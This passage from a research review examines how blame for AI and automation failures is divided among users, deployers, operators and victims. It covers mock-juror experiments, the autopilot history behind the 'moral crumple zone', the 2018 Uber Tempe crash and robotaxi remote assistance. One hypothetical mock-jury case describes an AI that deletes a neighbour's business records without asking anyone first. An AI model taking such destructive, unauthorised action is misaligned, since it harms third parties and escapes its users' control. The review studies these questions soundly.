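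Participants gave up their own time to involve the AI, so the delay is better evidence of a real motive than a rating on a scale. The stakes were still low, and no one had to explain a failure to a boss or a court. The findings concern how Allocators dealt with their own sense of responsibility, and other people may not accept the excuse. In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, for example, participants held people partly responsible for a crash just for choosing to ride in a driverless car.

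### An AI teammate or a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ran four studies, none preregistered, with 1,801 English speakers from an online research panel. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. An investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but participants were not told which member had caused it.

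Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. Depending on the version, they imagined being the employee or judged someone else. The table shows the employee's average share. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Study and mistake | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner | Cohen's d |
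|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (302 people): discriminatory lending | One's own | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| Study 2 (602 people): falsified client finances | Another employee's | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Study 2: filing error | Another employee's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Study 3 (296 people): loans that clients could not repay | One's own | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Study 4 (601 people): discriminatory lending | One's own | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
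| Study 4: discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

In every comparison, the employee got more of the responsibility with an AI partner, but in the first study, participants with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. In the second study, participants rated how autonomous the two team members were relative to each other. The employee scored about 70 out of 100 next to an AI and about 53 next to a colleague. This difference accounted for roughly 5 of the 12 points of extra responsibility. On this account, people see an AI as bound by its instructions and assigned role, so the human is the one who could have questioned the decision. In the path model of blame, that corresponds to the capacity to prevent the harm. They also tested whether an AI partner threatens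 people's self-worth, and whether people assign the AI less responsibility because they see less of a mind in it. Neither explained the effect.

The findings of Nyilasy and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Dong and Bocian largely because the two papers made different comparisons. Dong and Bocian mainly compared judgments of oneself with judgments of others when an AI was involved. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and only their fourth study made both comparisons. With an AI partner, participants gave themselves 56 and an employee called Jo 64. With a human partner, they gave themselves 45 and Jo 55. They went easier on themselves than on Jo by a similar amount in both cases. These figures therefore show both a self-serving bias and an opposing effect of having an AI partner, although Nyilasy and colleagues describe their effect as strong enough to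 override the bias. People still excuse themselves, but they find it easier to pass responsibility to a human colleague than to a machine.

The studies had no condition in which the employee worked alone, so they cannot show whether adding an AI to someone's work lowers their sense of responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports growing evidence that it does. Longin and colleagues' results also point that way, since observers held a driver less responsible when the AI warning system was on. Both results could be right, because employees may feel more responsible when an AI replaces a colleague but less responsible when an AI helps with work they used to do alone.

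The slider also shaped the answers because it offered only two parties. Every point not assigned to the AI went to the employee, and participants could not blame the bank or the firm that supplied the software. Participants also disagreed more about an AI partner than about a human one. In the second study's case of falsified finances, the standard deviation was 23 points with the AI and 11 with the human colleague. Across the cases with the colleague, most answers were near an even split.

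If perceived autonomy drives the effect, describing the AI as having broad authority to decide should weaken or even reverse it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing this in future work. They also note that they measured stated responsibility, not behaviour such as reporting an error or accepting a sanction. Participants who took 56 percent of the responsibility in an imagined audit had no job at risk, and a real loan officer facing dismissal might answer differently.

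### Keeping the credit

In 2023, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a credit–blame asymmetry, in which people who use AI to produce something get less credit for good results but keep the blame for bad ones. The driving experiment by Longin and colleagues partly supports this, because participants reduced the driver's responsibility for using an AI assistant more when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver had one. However, driving with a warning system is very different from writing an essay with a chatbot, and the participants were judging someone else.

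Users who expect to lose credit in this way have a reason to play down the AI's part in a success. Dong and Bocian found some evidence that people keep credit for themselves. When the player in their second study split the $10 evenly, participants judged themselves more positively than Riley, regardless of Delphi's verdict. The gap was small (partial eta squared of 0.01). Dong and Bocian conclude that people share blame with an AI but not credit.

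The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Delphi had given a verdict on keeping $8, and Dong and Bocian inferred from it how Delphi would have judged an even split, so participants in the fair version had no direct advice to share the credit with. Participants also rated praise or blame only for the player, so the study did not measure how much credit they would give Delphi. The Tesla study does not settle the matter either, because participants rated the car's agency only once, after reading about both the crash and the safe stop.

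The designers and software developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* gave similar accounts of their own jobs. They claimed decisions as their own but blamed errors on the tool, which fits the self-serving bias. Their accounts don't show how large the effect is or how often they credited the AI with a success. In creative work, a user's claim to credit can also affect who owns the result, though ownership depends on the rules of legal authorship as well as on praise.

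### Blaming AI at work

Workplace evidence involves more realistic stakes than the imagined cases but is less controlled. According to the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey report published by the workplace software company Glean, 28 percent of workers now blame their own mistakes on AI. The report gives the example of Michael, a financial analyst who skims an AI summary and sends it to his chief financial officer without opening the source file. When three figures turn out to be wrong, he blames the tool.

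Michael's case also shows why the 28 percent figure is hard to interpret. He failed to check the summary, but the AI produced the wrong numbers, so blaming it is partly fair. A worker who blames an AI for an error it did make is giving an incomplete account rather than inventing an excuse. The 28 percent figure also comes from a company that sells workplace AI software, and it depends on what workers were willing to admit.

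Employers can make it easier for workers to blame AI. Some companies give their AI agents names and place them on the organisation chart alongside human staff. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that this practice can change how people evaluate work and who takes responsibility for it. Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that employees who worked with human-like AI tools became lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. This is Kropp's interpretation of their motives, which are harder to observe than their behaviour.

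PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* repeats a participant's account of colleagues who said "Kevin made a mistake" whenever errors appeared, blaming an AI system called Kevin. Wiles responds that a person owns every agent and will have to answer for what it does. The workers may well have been protecting themselves, but some may have been repeating their employer's description, since a company that gives software a name and a job title has already described it as a colleague who can make mistakes.

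## Where blame goes when the AI cannot be held liable

An AI system is not a legal person in American courts, so nobody can sue it and a jury cannot assign it a share of the fault. A court has to ask which people or companies were responsible for it, such as whoever was meant to be checking its work. If a juror privately thinks the AI was 20 percent to blame for a harm, the juror has to assign that 20 percent to a person or a company.

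Many people want to hold an AI that causes harm responsible. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents stories in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused a medical or military harm. Participants held the machines moderately responsible and wanted to punish them, though less than they wanted to punish the human. But they opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to compensate anyone, and they doubted that punishment would deter a machine.

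Blame leakage happens when blame first assigned to an AI system shifts to the user or victim instead of the deployer. This is one way that blaming the AI could save a deployer money, even in a court that will not treat the AI as a culprit.

### Three rounds of judgment

The term comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, a study in which 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They first taught participants a simplified version of legal fault. An act counted as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented lawsuits, each over a $100,000 loss. In every case the victim sued both the AI's user and the company that developed and deployed the AI.

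| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a novelist's unpublished book to an AI. The company trains the AI on it, and the AI later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. | 37.1% |
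| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan despite its warning and adds a fast that his friend suggested. The fast damages his kidneys. | 9.5% |

In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned a legal rule about damages and divided it again, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe. The researchers reminded them of their previous answers each time, so any changes were probably deliberate.

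Of the 190 participants who passed a check on the facts of both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants did this much more often in the two cases where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm than in the kidnapping case, where the police could not tell whether the scammer had used the AI recording, or the weight-loss case, where a doctor testified that the AI's plan was safe. This fits the path model of blame, in which people first judge who caused the event.

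Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about how separate it was from its deployer. In the data-loss case, one gave the AI 65 percent of the fault because it had "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company had not been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 percent but wrote that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". A company that describes its system as autonomous would presumably benefit if jurors reasoned like the first participant.

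How human-like participants thought AI was had only a weak relationship with how much they blamed it. At the end of the study, they rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The fault they assigned to the AI had a correlation of 0.12 with their ratings of planning and self-control and 0.11 with their ratings of feelings, and neither was clearly different from zero. In Joo's experiments, by contrast, describing the AI as human-like increased the blame people placed on it.

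However, the mock jurors rated real products such as ChatGPT, not the AI in the story. Two-thirds of them gave those products a zero for both pain and pleasure, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. Someone can be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing and still hold a program that deletes files partly responsible.

### Where fifteen points can go

In the first round of the manuscript case, three participants each assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When they could no longer assign fault to the AI, each dealt with those 15 points differently.

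One gave them all to the deployer. Another scaled the other parties' shares up to 100 in roughly the same ratio, giving 12, 47 and 41, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". The third changed the balance, giving 25 to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user.

To measure these differences, let V, D and U be the shares of the victim, deployer and user, with a 1 for the first round and a 2 for the second, and let *a* be the AI's share in the first round. Absolute leakage compares the second-round answer with one in which the deployer takes on the AI's whole share:

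Absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = *a* − (D₂ − D₁)

Proportional leakage compares it with one in which all three shares grow in the same ratio:

Proportional leakage = [V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − *a*)] + [U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − *a*)] = 100D₁/(100 − *a*) − D₂

| Second-round answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer absorbs everything | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
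| Exact proportional rescaling | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

The third participant's absolute leakage is larger than the AI's original 15 points because the deployer's own share also fell by 10 points, although the participant had learned nothing new about the deployer's conduct. If each defendant owes only its own share, the deployer would pay $30,000 of the $100,000 loss instead of the $55,000 it would owe after absorbing the AI's share.

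The full absorption benchmark treats a company as responsible for its AI, much as an employer is responsible for its staff. The researchers use it for comparison without endorsing it. The rescaling benchmark resembles how many American courts and statutes handle the share of a party that cannot pay. In a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court divided such a share between two parties who were 10 and 40 percent at fault, raising their shares to 20 and 80 percent.

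### How often blame leaked

Across all four cases, 97 answers had given the AI some fault. The researchers counted blame as leaking only when the victim's or user's share rose above the benchmark by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers (73 percent). It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

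By the proportional measure, blame shifted in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent): only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10 and to both in 3. The measure excludes two answers that had put all the fault on the AI, because rescaling is undefined for them.

In about 45 of the 71 answers, the victim and user gained no more than rescaling would have given them, so those participants may have had no particular view about who should answer for the AI. The 26 answers in which the victim and user gained more, about 7 percent of all 389 valid answers, are better evidence that removing the AI favours the deployer.

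Even among those 26, some may be due to rounding. In *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020), participants divided the responsibility for a car accident. Those who read about the same accident gave the defendant widely varying shares, and they preferred multiples of ten. If someone starts from the manuscript case's shares of 10, 40, 35 and 15 and rounds the new shares to 10, 45 and 45, the user's share is 3.8 points above the proportional benchmark and the answer counts as leakage. Rounding to 10, 50 and 40 would instead favour the victim and the user.

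The mock jurors' answers also suggest that their rankings of the parties by fault are more trustworthy than the exact percentages they assigned. Before dividing the fault, they answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it could have prevented the harm. In the second round, a party the jurors judged worse on these questions received at least as much fault as the other party in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But two parties that got identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance.

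Two features of the design also make the leakage figures hard to interpret. No comparison group answered the same question twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers anyway. And about a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which included no evidence that the company had contributed to the harm. Participants who moved the AI's share of the blame to the user in those cases arguably had good reason to do so.

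Participants who read Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story rated the developer who had ignored a safety test as better able to foresee the hacking than the user who had ordered it. A victim's lawyer may therefore be able to limit leakage by showing what the company knew.

### When jurors see what their percentages cost

Jurors might move some of the fault back to the deployer if they realised that blaming the user would leave the victim short of money. The third round tested something close to this. The researchers told about two-thirds of participants about a rule under which a single percentage point of fault can decide whether a victim gets anything, or whether one defendant can be made to pay for the other. They told the rest about rules without a threshold.

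Few people changed their answers enough to alter the outcome. Among those who knew about a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, which was not told about the threshold, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same line. No single rule had a clear effect, but with all four combined, outcomes that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

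The participants who did cross a threshold usually justified it with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent, the point at which the deployer could owe the full damages. The participant's stated reason was that the deployer might have led the user to believe the manuscript was safe, though nothing in the case suggested this. Another cut the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent but repeated the reasons given for 50 almost word for word.

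*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) reports an older experiment that found a larger response. Juries put more of the fault on defendants when they knew that a plaintiff with about half the fault would get nothing, so plaintiffs won more often. But the informed juries also awarded less money, and the total cost to defendants did not change significantly. The mock jurors in the AI cases could not reduce the award, because the damages were fixed at $100,000.

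### Testing the words themselves

The mock-juror experiment shows where people redirect blame they have already placed on an AI. It cannot show whether a company can increase that blame or its leakage by calling a system autonomous, because everyone who judged a given case read the same description. The wording differed only between cases. The data-loss case said the AI "assumed" that old records were irrelevant, while the kidnapping case presented the AI as one of several voice-cloning tools. Participants blamed the AI more in the data-loss case, but it had also done more there, so the wording may not explain the difference.

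The setting was also far from a trial. Participants read a paragraph instead of hearing witnesses and lawyers, and they decided alone, so nobody could challenge a juror who wanted to shift the AI's share to the victim. The study also began by inviting them to blame the AI, which a court does not do, and this may have encouraged some participants to treat it as a culprit. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it.

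Three other experiments did vary how they described the AI, but their results conflict on who benefits. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read that a chatbot called Dr. A.I. had recommended a dangerous cold remedy. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the remedy. In the other, the remedy "was generated by" the chatbot.

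The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the first version, where the AI was the actor (72 out of 100), than in the second (69), so the wording did not shift blame away from the company on average. A regression that allowed the effect to vary with experience of AI did find less responsibility for the company when the AI was the actor. But the effect estimated by such a model depends on the reader's experience, so the result is weak evidence about readers in general. Ratings of the company also varied so much (a standard deviation of about 23 points) that a sample of 122 could reliably detect only average differences of about 12 points or more.

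The 2021 study by Lima and colleagues labelled each AI, robot or human either "completely autonomous" or "supervised by a human". Participants held the autonomous machines slightly more responsible than the supervised ones. When a machine was autonomous, they held its supervisor less responsible, but its manufacturer and the other parties connected with it more responsible. The labels also told participants whether a human supervised the machine, so the study did not test wording alone.

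Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a similar shift of credit and blame between humans. They described an AI art system either as an artist's tool or as an artist itself. Participants who read the second description assigned the human artist less responsibility and a smaller share of a $400,000 award or fine, and assigned more of both to the technologist who had developed the algorithm. If a jury reacted the same way, a user's claim that "the AI did it" would shift some of the blame from the user to the developer.

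A direct test could use the data-loss case and give all participants the same four facts: the user set the goal of fixing the website, the user gave the AI the server password, the AI chose to delete the files, and the company could have made it ask first. One group would then read a company statement saying that the system deleted the files on its own initiative. A second group would read one saying that the user deleted them with the company's tool, and a third would read no statement. From the start, the verdict form would list only the victim, the deployer and the user. Afterwards, the researchers would check that all three groups still agreed on the facts and that the statements had changed how autonomous the AI seemed.

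Three more groups could read the same versions without the four facts. If the company's statement shifted blame only in these groups, it would be doing so by changing what people assumed about the missing facts.

If answers varied as much as in Petersen and Almor's study, detecting a five-point difference in the deployer's share would take about 330 people per group, or roughly 2,000 for all six groups. A study in which participants deliberated would need far more people, because each jury of twelve would produce only one verdict.

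## Pilots, test drivers and remote staff who take the blame

The person nearest to an automated system when it fails is often an employee whose job is to watch it. If the company says this employee was in control, they can lose their job and end up with a criminal record. Aviation has the longest history of such cases, because pilots have flown with autopilots for more than a century.

### The autopilot and the pilot

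In their history of aviation autopilots, Elish and Hwang found that the press praised the machines as near-perfect from the start. A 1916 New York Times headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military plane flew from Newfoundland to England, controlled by punched cards. Time magazine called the plane's equipment a "commanding robot" and reported that most of the crew had little to do, so they played cards and read books. Readers of this coverage might have expected autopilot makers to take on more of the liability as their machines did more of the flying.

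Courts mostly did not blame the autopilot. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed while landing behind a large jet, and the court found that the pilot caused the crash by choosing not to use the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, an airliner hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The court decided that a warning in the equipment manual counted as a guard.

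Some cases went the other way. After an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger, a California appeals court made American Airlines prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. Another court upheld a verdict against the aircraft maker Piper because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Such evidence is rare, since a crash usually destroys it.

A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Another requires an autopilot to leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction when climbing, cruising or descending, and one second when manoeuvring or approaching to land. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support these times.

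Accident investigators also tended to blame the pilot. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed after takeoff in 1934, the official cause was the pilot's failure to try the right fuel tank. But the fuel gauge had not worked properly, and supervisors had never established how much fuel the plane used. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to crew error.

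That figure does not prove that investigators were unfair to pilots, because human mistakes will make up a larger share of the remaining accidents as equipment becomes more reliable. The history also doesn't show companies changing their descriptions, since the praise came largely from newspapers and the blame from courts and investigators. Elish and Hwang do suggest a motive, noting that pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot.

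### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from this history in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The term describes an operator with limited control who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to take over. The plane also switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A junior pilot wrongly pulled the nose up. The wings' angle to the air should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10. It reached 23 degrees and later 41.

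The design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to notice. The two pilots' controls gave no physical feedback, so neither knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. At 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

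The case supports Elish's idea only in part. The pilots had the authority to save the plane, and Elish agrees that they should have had enough time and knowledge to do so. But the plane gave them misleading signals, and two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. American news reports put more of the blame on the pilots than the official French report did. The French report named system feedback, training and communication among the causes, as well as the crew's responses. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

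Elish writes that an operator can end up taking the blame "accidentally or intentionally". Her account of certification shows how this can happen without anyone planning it or saying anything misleading. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, and it meets their standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If a confusing handover then causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be found to have failed.

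Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and months of inquiries had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the press reported them. This suggests that an operator is more likely to take the blame after a sudden, public accident in which they appear to have had a chance to act. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. But in experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed a machine less when a human had also erred, which is consistent with her idea.

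### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), based on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, adds the time of the alert.

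| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend | Still looking down; an attentive driver could now have seen Herzberg |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent but holds back its brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert that it is about to slow down | Looking at the road |
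| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It changed its classification several times, and each time it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not represent a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times and its test drivers reported meeting such pedestrians.

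Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the human time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. According to Wired, Volvo later tested 20 scenarios and found that this system would have prevented the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed in the other three.

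The NTSB also criticised how Uber supervised its test drivers. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Wired reports that five days before Herzberg's death, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to put a second person back in each car.

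Still, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages cases.

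### Why only the test driver faced charges

Maricopa County's prosecutors would normally have handled the case, but they had worked with Uber before, so they passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, and her office offered no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). It is unknown whether she thought the company had done nothing criminal or thought a jury would not convict it.

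Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision on other charges. She warned that the collision video probably did not show accurately what had happened, and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

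Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

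Uber also faced consequences. Within ten days it settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter, for a sum the daughter put in the low millions, and Arizona suspended its testing. It later closed its Tempe operation and laid off nearly 300 people. But Vasquez was the only person criminally charged. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports that headlines shifted from Uber to the distracted driver within days. The police contributed to this shift by publishing the video of her looking down.

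Uber's account of the crash fits the crumple zone pattern. Three days after the crash, according to the police report that Wired cites, Uber representatives told police and federal investigators that the system had recognised Herzberg but had done nothing to avoid her, because that was Vasquez's job. A few months earlier, Uber had boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week in its self-driving programme. The mileage had looked like evidence of the system's abilities, but in the meeting Uber's representatives treated the system as a tool under human supervision.

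The two statements still don't meet the test for a shift, because both can be true. Uber had always trained its test drivers to keep their hands just off the wheel and a foot above the brake, so Vasquez's duty to step in existed before the crash. Cars can cover 84,000 miles a week with drivers ready to stop them, and the mileage does not show how often the drivers had to intervene. Publicity that left this out could mislead without contradicting what Uber later told investigators. An insider who phoned the Tempe police called Uber "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

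### Can a person supervise a machine that seldom fails?

Elish's idea is open to objection when the operator is a trained employee like Vasquez, who was paid to prevent this kind of accident. Uber trained its test drivers for at least three weeks, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. It paid them about $20 to $24 an hour, and many were proud of the work. The company banned phones in the cars and fired nine drivers for using them. One of the nine, Flavio Beltran, who was fired for taking a photo on the road, told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse.

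The evidence that she was at fault is strong. Hulu's records show that her phone was streaming *The Voice* from 9:16 p.m., around the time the car reached its test route, until a minute after the crash. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash, and the police concluded that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a different phone, which would still mean she wasn't watching the road.

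Almost nobody can do the safety driver's job as Uber designed it. People who monitor a machine pay less attention the more reliable it is, an effect known as automation complacency. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, industrial monitoring and a ship that ran aground, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Vasquez had travelled the route more than 70 times, and on the night of the crash the car had asked her to take over only once, for a few seconds, in 39 minutes on the road.

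Wired's other examples suggest that she was not the only one with this problem. On his first day alone in a car, Adam Caplinger, a test driver in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light and reported himself. Managers then showed him a video in which he kept typing on his phone after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. When Google let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes in 2013, they typed, curled their eyelashes and slept, though they had been told to watch the road. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided that only full automation would be safe.

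Marc Green, writing on Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by accepting that people cannot stay alert in this role, then naming one person's failure to stay alert as the probable cause. The argument has force, but complacency explains why a driver's eyes would wander better than it explains why she would start a television show. She was badly placed to do the job, but she still broke its simplest rule. Her fault does not excuse Uber, which knew that its drivers used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them in under a year while hardly checking.

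Uber's changes after the crash show how much it could have done before. It put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second delay. In the path model of blame, Vasquez was obliged to prevent the crash but had a reduced capacity to do so, while Uber had both the obligation and the capacity for months. People can blame Uber more without blaming her less, although a prosecutor's decision about whom to charge can make it look otherwise.

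Her legal position was also stricter than the car's automation level would suggest. The Arizona State Law Journal classifies the car as Level 3, meaning the human only has to take over when asked, and the car alerted her a fifth of a second before the impact. But Uber's rules required her to watch constantly. Ordinary owners who use driver assistance have the same duty to watch, without the training or the wages. Stempel reports in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* that Tesla argued in the Florida case that the driver deserved sole blame.

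### Robotaxis and the people who help them

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but remote staff can help the cars when they request it in confusing situations. In 2024 Waymo compared this to phoning a friend for advice, and said that its software stays in control of the car. In February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee much the same thing, saying that the staff, some of them in the Philippines, give guidance but do not drive. Waymo gave customers and senators the same account of who decides how the car drives, so it did not shift its description to suit its audience. That account would also make it hard for Waymo to blame a remote worker for how a car drove, unless the worker had given the car wrong information.

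Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was less forthcoming about its remote staff. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that they had to step in every few miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, responded that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. Cruise could still call its cars driverless because no one was steering them remotely, but a passenger could easily have assumed that they needed no help at all.

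The press was looking closely at Cruise because of a collision in San Francisco a month earlier. A human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver caused the first impact, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. Cruise's first public statement described what the other driver did and how its own car braked hard, but left out the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits that month, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

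Cruise withheld what its car had done, which was worse than changing its account of who was in control. The effect was similar, because the remaining facts gave the car credit for braking and left the human with all the blame. Elish had raised a milder version of this concern about Google's test cars. Nearly all their accidents between 2015 and 2017 were blamed on human drivers in the published records. Many were rear-end collisions, and she suggested, without data on how the cars had braked, that they may have driven so cautiously that they surprised the people behind them.

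Tesla's robotaxis come closest to meeting the test. When the service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, nobody sat in the driver's seat, but a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla had no permit to carry passengers without a driver, an employee sat behind the wheel and supervised the software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the service in both places as a robotaxi service, while California's regulators treated the Bay Area cars as ordinary cars with human drivers. The function and period were the same, but the stakes differed. However, the term "robotaxi" is too vague to establish who could intervene, and Bay Area passengers could see the driver.

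In the crash reports it filed with federal regulators in 2025, Tesla withheld the narrative descriptions as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the software had made a mistake, the human monitor had failed to stop it, or another driver had hit the car.

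## Tesla driver-assistance crashes, in advertising and in court

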